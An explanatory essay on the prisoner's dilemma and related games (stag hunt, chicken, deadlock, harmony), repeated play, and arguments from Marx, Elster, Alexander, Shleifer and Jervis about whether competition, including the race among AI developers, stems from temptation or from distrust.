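# The prisoner's dilemma, capitalist competition and distrust in AI development races

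## The prisoner's dilemma and the games it is confused with

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each of two players does better by acting selfishly than by showing restraint, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both act selfishly than if both show restraint. Since the 1950s, economists, biologists and scholars of war have used it to explain arms races, overgrazed pastures and many other things. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to the companies and states competing to build the most capable AI systems.

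Why do rivals in that competition keep going fast when they say they would all be safer going slower? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite two leaders at Google. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has urged caution and warned that society may not be ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the thinking work that people do. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has pushed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Abraham and colleagues write that in such a race, even those who wish to be careful may feel compelled to rush.

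However, "compelled" covers two different explanations. Each side may be better off racing whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Or each side may be willing to slow down if the other does, and race only because it does not trust the other to do so, which is a stag hunt. The two games call for different remedies.

### The story and the numbers

The police hold two accomplices in separate cells, with enough evidence to convict them only of a minor offence. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a token one. Staying silent is called cooperating, meaning with the accomplice rather than the police, and confessing is called defecting.

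Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game for an experiment in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute then working largely on military strategy (Roth, 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners a few months later to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Tucker probably did not coin the name, though he is usually credited with it. The handout for his talk, which Rasmusen (2005) lists under May 1950, is titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the current name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

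Game theorists replace the prison sentences with payoffs, with higher numbers for results the player prefers. A player who defects alone gets T, the temptation, while the one who cooperates alone gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table below and in later ones, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

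| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 5. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 and defecting brings 1. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. A player with these payoffs does not need to guess what the other will do, or even know what the other wants.

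Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. If one player switched to cooperating while the other still defected, the one who switched would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

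Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give the same result, and the size of the gaps does not matter when the players meet only once. The payoffs do not have to represent selfish wants. Two charities with different good causes can do less for both causes by competing for the same donors than by sharing a campaign. Ordinary trade has the same structure when nothing enforces the bargain. If two people agree to swap goods by post, each would do best by receiving the other's parcel and sending nothing.

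### Four neighbouring games

*The Parable of the Prisoners* (Guerra-Pujol, 2013) counts 78 possible two-person games in which each player has two moves and ranks the four outcomes from best to worst. Most of them have nothing to do with cooperation, but four are similar enough to the prisoner's dilemma to be confused with it: the stag hunt, chicken, deadlock and harmony. Two differences between payoffs distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from all of these except deadlock, which can be told apart by comparing P with R. T − R is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, so it measures temptation. P − S is the loss a player avoids by defecting against someone who defects, so it measures how much a player has to fear from cooperating. With the payoffs above, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so both favour defection.

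Lower T from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone. The result is a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A more familiar example is two people in a boat with one oar each, who can cross the lake only if both row. A player who defects against a cooperating partner now scores one point less than by cooperating, so there is no temptation to defect. Players may still fear cooperating, since a player who cooperates alone still gets nothing. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and each player's best move depends on what they expect the other to do.

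If T goes back to 5 and P falls from 1 to −1, the game becomes chicken.

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but a crash is worse for both. The snowdrift game has the same structure. A snowdrift blocks the road between two cars, and each driver would like to stay warm while the other digs, but would rather dig alone than spend the night there. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but here a player who is sure the other will defect does better to cooperate. In both pure-strategy equilibria, one player defects and the other cooperates.

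Raising P from 1 to 4, above the reward for cooperating, gives deadlock.

| Deadlock | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Two neighbours could pool their garden tools, but each prefers to keep a separate set, so they do. T − R and P − S are both positive, so defection (keeping separate tools) is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But P is larger than R, so no other outcome would be better for both neighbours.

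Harmony differs from the prisoner's dilemma by two changes: T falls to 2 and P to −1.

| Harmony | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In harmony, cooperation is the dominant strategy. Two shopkeepers who sweep the pavement outside their own doors, because a clean entrance brings in customers, keep the street clean without any agreement. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018), which calls this game Concord, shows how swapping the ranking of outcomes turns one game into another. Swapping the best two outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, swapping the worst two turns it into chicken, and making both swaps turns it into harmony.

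Laws and treaties can make such changes, and small differences in their design can change which game results. A fine of 3 points that falls only on a player who defects while the other cooperates lowers T to 2. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which the players must still trust each other. If the fine falls on every defector, it also lowers P to −2, and the game becomes harmony. Insurance that compensates the victim, raising S from 0 to 2, removes the fear but leaves the temptation, and the game becomes chicken. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), a study of how states cooperate with no authority above them, gives military examples of reducing both temptation and fear. A state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones reduces what it could gain by a surprise attack, and with it the adversary's fear of one.

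The games are easy to confuse because an observer usually sees only the moves. When two rivals both defect, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, or in a stag hunt that has settled in its worse equilibrium. Oye advises, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". It makes sense to ask why the players missed a shared gain only after ruling out deadlock.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt turn out differently when one player moves first and the other sees the move. In the stag hunt, both players cooperate. Once the first has cooperated, the second gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so the first can cooperate and expect the same in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so the first player expects defection and defects too. David Hume described this case in the eighteenth century with two farmers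 whose corn ripens on different days. Neither helps the other, because the farmer who is helped first would gain nothing by returning the help, and both lose their harvests.

Real rivals may also want different things. Suppose one player has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of the stag hunt. The second player would gladly cooperate with a cooperator. But if she knows her rival's payoffs, she knows that he will defect, so her distrust is accurate and she defects too. Each gets 1, although only he would gain by defecting against a cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a form of the prisoner's dilemma that depends on what the players know about each other. Both would cooperate if he moved first and could not take the move back. She would match his move, so he would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

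### More than two players

Game theorists usually extend the dilemma to larger groups with the public goods game. Each of n players has a sum of money and may put it into a common pot or keep it. The organiser multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they paid in. A player who contributes one unit gets back m/n of it. If m is less than n, that is a loss, so keeping the money is the dominant strategy. If m is more than 1, everyone does better when all contribute than when nobody does.

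With four players who each start with 10 units and m = 2, everyone ends with 20 if all contribute and 10 if none do. If only one player refuses, that player ends with 25 and the other three with 15 each. If only one contributes, that player ends with 5. The payoffs 25, 20, 10 and 5 are in the same order as T, R, P and S.

Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", from a 1968 article in *Science*, has payoffs similar to those of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 10 units but does 15 units of damage to the grazing, which all ten bear equally. The owner bears 1.5 units of the damage and so gains 8.5. If every herder adds a cow, each earns 10 and loses 15. The parallel is imperfect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because leaving the pasture unused is also wasteful. The best level of restraint is therefore less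 than total.

A free rider in the public goods example takes advantage of the others but still leaves them better off, at 15, than if everybody refused. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a worse case, the "foul dealer". If every state but one disarms, the holdout can subjugate the rest, who are then worse off than if nobody had disarmed. A group can go on cooperating despite some free riders, but a single foul dealer may be enough to end the cooperation.

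Stag hunts can also have many players. A single polluter may be enough to spoil a lake, so each resident's restraint is wasted unless all the others show it. The more residents there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will hold back. If ten parties must all hold back, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to do so, the chance that the other nine all will is only about 39 per cent.

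### Playing again and again

Rivals in business or diplomacy usually meet more than once, and a player who expects to meet the other again has to weigh the immediate gain from defecting against later retaliation. Whether this encourages cooperation depends on whether the players know when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, nobody can retaliate later, so they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It works even if both players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds.

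The argument is fragile, though, because it assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if one player thinks there is some chance that the other just copies the first player's previous move, cooperation until close to the end can again be an equilibrium. John Nash doubted from the start that people would reason back through a hundred rounds, as he wrote in comments on the RAND experiment (reprinted by Roth). Oye objects on more practical grounds that governments do not generally know which round will be the last.

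When the game is repeated with no known last round, cooperating can be in each player's interest. Nash's comments already contain the standard demonstration, in which both players cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both always defect. Game theorists now call this strategy "grim". The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is the same.

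A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, worth in total

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

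For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly that value the two choices are worth 6 points each. At 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. A bigger prize for defecting demands more patience: if T rises to 11, the threshold rises to 0.8, and if T rises to 101, to 0.98. (The usual treatment also requires that 2R be more than T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other.)

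Cooperation is possible above the threshold, but not guaranteed. The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a vast range of outcomes as equilibria, from mutual cooperation in every round to mutual cooperation in none. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, however much they value the future. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s made one cooperative strategy, tit for tat, famous, but they did not eliminate the other equilibria.

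The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the threshold because the derivation assumes that the other player will cooperate until given cause to stop. Without that assumption, S enters the calculation, as when δ is 0.9, each player chooses at the outset between the grim strategy and constant defection, and payoffs are added up over the whole game.

| Repeated dilemma, δ = 0.9 | Other plays grim | Other always defects |
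|---|---|---|
| Play grim | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Always defect | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a stag hunt. Bruns likewise argues, in general terms, that repetition turns the dilemma into a game where cooperating is best if the other player does it too. Players who are patient enough to resist the temptation to defect may therefore still doubt that the other will cooperate.

All of this holds only if players can see a defection. Oye gives examples from the Cold War and trade. Governments could not always detect breaches of arms control agreements or hidden export subsidies, and the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as a breach of détente. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a cheat goes unnoticed for k rounds and collects T each round, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With the usual payoffs, the required discount factor rises from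 0.5 to 0.71 when discovery takes two rounds, and to 0.93 when it takes ten. Verification, meaning any way for one side to check that the other is keeping an agreement, works in part by shortening that delay.

The game must also continue, with payoffs that stay roughly the same. Oye contrasts military budgets, which governments set every year, with a surprise attack that may leave the victim unable to reply. Such an attack is close to a single-round game, however long the two states have been neighbours. A race for a technology that gave its first owner a lasting lead would also be close to a single-round game.

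Finally, the injured player must be able and willing to retaliate. Governments cannot always change course, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist the cancellation of a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. Retaliation also hurts the player who carries it out. Under the grim strategy, the punisher's score falls from 3 points a round to 1, as does the offender's, so two players who are free to talk after a breach both have reason to let it pass.

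## The argument that market competition is a prisoner's dilemma

Many critics of capitalism argue that competition keeps firms from learning restraint as patient players can, even though firms in the same market usually meet year after year. Restraint, such as shorter working hours, less pollution or later product launches, often costs money. A firm that pays for it must charge more or earn less than a rival that does not. It loses customers and investors to that rival until it drops the restraint or closes. Owners expect this, so they adopt even practices they dislike.

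### Marx, Elster and Alexander

Karl Marx made this argument about the working day in *Capital Volume One* (1867). English employers in the mid-nineteenth century were working adults and children to exhaustion. Marx argued that this would eventually hurt the employers too, since the countryside could not supply replacements for ever, but each employer, like a speculator in a bubble, hoped that the crash would fall on his neighbour. Overwork therefore did not "depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because free competition imposed it on all of them as an external, coercive law.

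A footnote gives two cases. Early in 1863, 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for legislation on child labour. They wrote that they deplored the evils of the trade, but that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement". In the second case, when cotton became expensive, the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn all agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The richer manufacturers, who both spun and wove, took advantage of the lower output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign.

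These employers wanted a rule that they could not make for themselves, which could happen in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In 1832, John Stuart Mill described something close to a stag hunt in a passage on child labour, which Ertürk (2019) quotes in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*. Mill wrote that everybody would gain from a common rule, but that nobody has an interest in following it "unless he has some assurance that others will do so too". Ertürk instead models the employers with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which an owner would break the rule even with that assurance.

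The factory inspectors whom Marx quotes met many owners who fit the second description. After Parliament limited working hours, some mills started 15 minutes early, finished 15 minutes late and trimmed the meal breaks. This added 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year. One owner told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would be worth £1,000 a year to him. According to the inspectors, such owners expected not to be caught, and knew that they would still profit if they were.

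The social theorist Jon Elster restated Marx in terms of game theory in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985). Elster thought Marx too often wrote as if a class could act as one person. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he objected to Marx's idea that competition between firms is logically secondary to "capital in general". Elster wanted to start from individuals and ask when each of them would bear a cost for the group. His answer uses three quantities: the gain from cooperation (R − P), the free-rider gain (T − R) and the loss from unilateralism (P − S). The last two measure temptation and fear.

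Elster applied the same reasoning to workers. A worker who stays out of the union still gets the higher wage it wins, so in money terms joining is a prisoner's dilemma. If workers come to care about one another, the dilemma may become an assurance game, or stag hunt. Elster found that plausible for the early labour movement, but he thought joint action by capitalists was much harder to explain except by long-term self-interest.

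Some of the traps in Elster's book are not prisoner's dilemmas. In one, each employer would like to pay his own workers little while other firms' workers earn enough to buy his goods. Elster argued that employers "act on mutually incompatible assumptions about one another", which makes the problem a mistake that better information might correct. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel (1989), in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, replied that price competition forces an employer to treat wages as a cost to cut, whatever he believes about total demand. This implies that cutting wages is a dominant strategy, so Mandel's account is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Elster's.

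Robert Paul Wolff's more basic complaint, in *Methodological Individualism and Marx* (1990), was that Elster was so taken with simple pictures of the prisoner's dilemma that he forgot to ask whether their sums and differences correspond to anything in the real world. This is a fair criticism of much of the writing on competition, which asserts the order of the payoffs without measuring them.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a popular recent version of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which takes its name from an ancient god of child sacrifice, by way of a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He argues that people competing for one thing, such as profit, may find that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Once one competitor does this, the others must follow or be replaced. They end up in the same positions relative to one another, but all are worse off.

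One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 and the others earn $699. A farmer gains $299 by switching off, however many others have already done so.

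A reply on the blog Nintil, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness can win if the figure is only 95 per cent. Whether niceness can win at 95 per cent depends on how many people the harm reaches. Suppose a farmer counts each dollar that somebody else loses as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other farmers $999, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off. He would leave it on only if he counted each dollar as at least 30 cents. But if his waste also cost 10,000 villagers $1 each, five cents would be enough, because he would count the total harm as about $550. A farmer who ignored other people's losses would still earn more, and might buy the others out.

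### Who pays when firms defect

Two firms sell the same product. If both keep the price high, each earns 10, and if both cut it, each earns 5. If only one cuts, it takes most of the customers and earns 15, leaving the other with 2.

| Pricing game | Other keeps price high | Other cuts price |
|---|---|---|
| Keep price high | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| Cut price | 15, 2 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because cutting the price is each firm's dominant strategy, but the firms lose a combined 10 when both do it. The table leaves out their customers, however. If customers buy the same amount at the lower price, they save the 10 that the firms lose. Normally they also buy more, and some people can afford the product for the first time, so customers gain more than the firms lose. If customers gain 14, society is better off by 4. Customers are in a similar position to the police, who want both prisoners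 to confess.

Suppose the firms are breweries on a river, and defecting means dumping waste instead of treating it. Let their payoffs be the same as in the price example. A brewery that dumps alone can undercut the other, and if both dump, the dirty water harms the beer of both. People downstream lose 14. Unlike in the price example, everybody has reason to want the breweries to cooperate.

If the breweries draw their water from somewhere else, dumping does not harm them. Each might then earn 12 when both dump, because both save the cost of treatment. This makes the game a deadlock, so the breweries would reject an agreement to treat their waste even if somebody offered to enforce it.

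| Both firms defect by | Firms' total, both restrained | Firms' total, both defecting | Effect of defecting on others | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting prices | 20 | 10 | +14 | +4 |
| Dumping, own water spoiled | 20 | 10 | −14 | −24 |
| Dumping, own water clean | 20 | 24 | −14 | −10 |

The claim that competition is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not an objection to competition until we know who else gains or loses. Harmful conduct by firms also does not show that they want to be rescued from it. The Staffordshire potters' petition is useful evidence that those employers did, since employers in a deadlock would have had no reason to ask for a law.

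Real agreements often mix the two kinds of restraint. Marx offered Blackburn as a more striking example than the potteries, but the mills there shortened their hours because cotton was expensive. This limited output, which makes the case closer to the pricing game. The Factory Acts, which limited working hours in England, are the subject of a similar dispute. Ertürk sees them as solving a problem that all employers shared, but he also reports a rival view, in which large cotton-mill owners backed a shorter day because it let them cut output and raise prices. The Acts could have done both. Rivals who agree to slow down for safety may therefore face suspicion that they are protecting their profits, and competition authorities have to consider that possibility.

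Repetition can also sustain bad agreements as well as good ones. With these payoffs, firms need a discount factor of at least (15 − 10) / (15 − 5), or 0.5, to sustain cooperation in both the pricing game and the first brewery game, so firms patient enough to keep the river clean are also patient enough to keep prices high.

### Capitalism or rivalry in general

Alexander considers whether Moloch is simply capitalism, and answers that capitalism is a big part of it but "doesn't quite fit". Several of his ten examples have little to do with markets, including arms races, cancer, and populations that grow until they have eaten any surplus. Others concern governments, such as states that keep lowering taxes to attract business.

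Socialist states have had such rivalries with one another too, which suggests that private ownership is not the cause. The Soviet Union and China massed troops along their border and fought there in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Nationalising two rival companies would not help much if they then belonged to two rival governments. In each of these rivalries, no authority could make both sides keep a bargain.

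Marx nevertheless thought capitalism was special because production for sale removes a limit on the work that a master demands. Where people produce mainly for their own use, their wants set some limit. His example is the American South, where slave owners began working people to death in as little as seven years once cotton exports became vital. This argument concerns the strength of the temptation, so it is compatible with the same structure existing outside capitalism. Losing is also more serious in markets in one respect, because companies go bankrupt far more often than states disappear.

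Writers on AI tend to group several causes of racing together. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, asked in early 2025 why companies that had called for caution were now racing, and answered that incentives sometimes overwhelm moral constraints. The incentives it lists include market share, rivalry with China, high pay, and researchers' wish to make a discovery first. It also quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". A scientist who would build the system for that reason even without rivals is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement between companies would not remove the motive.

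### Commerce as a source of trust

An older tradition holds that trade makes people better behaved. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce softens manners and inclines trading nations to peace by making them depend on each other. He was less hopeful about its effect on individuals, and thought that people in thoroughly commercial countries put a price on even small acts of kindness.

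Adam Smith gave a more exact reason in his lectures at Glasgow in the 1760s. A merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain by any one fraud. Ambassadors are less honest, Smith said, because nations deal with each other only a few times in a century and can gain more from a trick than they lose in reputation. Game theorists formalized this reasoning about two hundred years later in the theory of repeated games. But Smith did not want all traders to cooperate. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he warned that people of the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices.

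The economist Albert Hirschman compared the two traditions in "Rival Interpretations of Market Society" (1982), one holding that commerce civilises people and the other that the market wears away the moral habits it depends on. He suggested that both could be true of the same society at the same time.

Smith's and Marx's accounts are easier to reconcile when one considers whom a trader is dealing with. Smith's merchant is honest with his customers and suppliers, who can take their business elsewhere. Marx's manufacturer may be equally honest with them while working the children in his mill to exhaustion. A good reputation among buyers protects outsiders such as these children only if the buyers know how they are treated and care enough to pay more.

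### Shleifer's two answers

The economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition affects ethical conduct differently in the short run and the long run. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and buy more of it when they are richer. If one firm hires children and cuts its prices, its rivals earn less, so even in milder markets they are willing to pay less to avoid doing the same. In the harshest markets, they must copy the firm or close.

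This makes the theory more selective than the usual complaint about greed. Shleifer distinguishes two kinds of bribe. An importer may pay a customs officer to charge less duty, which lowers the importer's costs. His competitors then have to bribe too, and neither party to the bribe has any reason to report it. Alternatively, an official may demand a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit. That raises costs, so the victim has a reason to complain, and competition between firms does not spread it. (Officials who had to buy their own jobs may demand both kinds.)

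Another of his examples is the manipulation of company accounts during the technology bubble of the late 1990s. The pressure came from competition for investors' money. Young firms that funded their operations by issuing shares needed a high share price to survive, and flattering accounts helped raise it.

Shleifer doubts that the obvious remedies are strong enough. Consumers may eventually turn against child labour, but until then most want cheap shoes. Moral appeals work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more than its rivals. Governments can ban a practice, but he expects bans to fail often when the practice cuts costs, especially where enforcement is weak.

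Shleifer concludes, however, that competition is likely to promote ethical behaviour in the long run. He argues that competition drives innovation and growth, and that richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and by funding enforcement. Their ideas of what is ethical may also improve. He supports both his short-run and long-run arguments with examples and reasoning rather than measurements, and experimenters have since tried to test the effect of competition directly. The long-run benefits also take time, so they offer little protection against harm that happens before societies become richer and that money cannot undo.

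Later theory has made even the short-run half less certain. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) note in an early version of their paper that businesspeople often excuse themselves by saying "If I don't do it, someone else will". In the later version, *The Morality of Markets* (2023), they model suppliers who judge their acts by the consequences, and find that intense competition does not drive out such ethics, except that highly ethical suppliers and non-profits may lower their standards. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and later added a for-profit subsidiary, might fit this exception.

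Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, also finds that the result depends on the market. In his model, a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new entrants by finding niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

### What law and liability change

In actual markets, contracts, courts, inspectors and customers who remember past dealings restrain firms, as do their rivals. Much of the argument so far leaves out every restraint except the rivals. Two people who would be foolish to swap goods by post on trust alone can do it safely if a court will enforce the bargain.

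Liability can do the same for outsiders. In the first brewery game, suppose that each brewery that dumps does 7 of harm downstream and has to pay for it. Dumping alone now earns 8 instead of 15, and when both dump, each loses 2, so the game becomes harmony. If the victims win only half their cases, the average bill is 3.5. Dumping alone then earns 11.5 and dumping together earns each brewery 1.5. The game becomes chicken, in which each brewery does better by dumping only if the other does not. Liability is also limited by what a company owns, so a firm that risks causing far more damage than it could ever pay for does not face the full cost in advance, however good the courts are.

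An unenforced law does not change employers' payoffs. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to carry them out, and Marx calls them a dead letter. Even after 1833, when there were inspectors, the magistrates who heard their cases were often factory owners. Ertürk argues that organised workers helped to enforce the law because they could punish employers who broke it.

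He shows the effect with a model of many employers. Without penalties, each employer earns more by breaking the law, however many others obey it. A penalty reduces the payoff from breaking the law by the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it. If this reduction is large enough, obeying pays better once the number of law-abiding employers passes a threshold, and heavier or more certain penalties lower that threshold. Below it, each employer still does better by breaking the law. Moderate enforcement can therefore turn the employers' prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

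## Whether defection comes from temptation or from distrust

An employer in a stag hunt will obey the law if he expects his competitors to obey it, but in a prisoner's dilemma he will break it whatever he expects them to do.

Let q be the chance, in one player's estimate, that the other will cooperate. By defecting instead of cooperating, the player gains T − R if the other cooperates and P − S if the other defects. The average gain from defecting is therefore

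q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

In a prisoner's dilemma both differences are positive, so the expected gain from defecting is positive whatever q is. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 1 + q, so more trust makes defection more attractive.

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who know each other's payoffs will also distrust each other, and rightly, because each can work out that the other will defect. But this distrust results from the payoffs and does not cause the defection, since both would still defect without it. Evidence that two rivals distrust each other, such as surveys of how arms racers saw each other, therefore does not show which game they are in.

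*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and notes that the terms refer to payoffs, not feelings. A company with calm directors may still stand to lose a great deal by cooperating alone. Experimenters can separate greed from fear by changing one payoff at a time.

### How much trust a stag hunt requires

In a stag hunt R is larger than T, so the first term in the formula is negative and enough trust can make cooperation the better choice. Cooperating pays more when

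qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

Collecting the terms gives q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S), and therefore

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/3. A player who thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to cooperate expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. The player therefore defects, even though they prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome and believe the other will probably cooperate. At 70 per cent, the expected payoffs are 2.8 and 2.7, so the player cooperates.

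The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses a slightly harsher example in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. Hunting stag is then the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same, so a hunter who puts the chances at 50–50 goes after the hare. People are often bolder. In a series of experiments that Skyrms describes, hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round, although some groups later settled on hare.

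The threshold is very sensitive to S. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis considers a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day. He may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions a great deal. If S falls from 0 to −10 in the first example, the trust needed rises from 67 to 92 per cent, and if S rises to 1, it falls to 50 per cent.

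Jervis finds the same disagreement in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two sides could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about how bad it would be to hold back while the Soviets went ahead (S).

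### How suspicion feeds itself

A hunter may worry that one of the others does not understand the plan, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or has doubts about somebody else in the party. If he says so, the others will think he is more likely to leave. That makes them more likely to leave, so his worry becomes more reasonable.

States have a further problem, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe, but a British navy large enough to protect shipping lanes could also seize another country's colonies and stop its trade. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer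 to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy against Britain, but thinks the British overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade already were.

A government that does not see this effect will misread the response to its own weapons. At Senate hearings in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be a sign that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. Governments can also make the opposite mistake, which may be worse. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

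Planners can also leave mutual restraint out of their calculations. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared three possibilities for railways near the Persian-Afghan border: only Britain builds one, only Russia does, or both do. It recommended building, because Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone than if both did. Jervis notes that the memorandum never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither would build. This reasoning shows only that P is larger than S, which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. To tell the games apart, the army would have had to ask whether Britain would still want the railway if Russia was certain not to build one.

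Distrust can prevent cooperation even when only one side feels it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model two players who may each be either "normal", with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or "bad", which means they always defect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a normal player defects if they think the chance that the other is bad is above one in three. Suppose everybody knows that Anna is normal, but Anna thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Boris is bad, so she defects. Boris is also normal and trusts Anna's motives, but he can predict that she will defect, so he defects as well.

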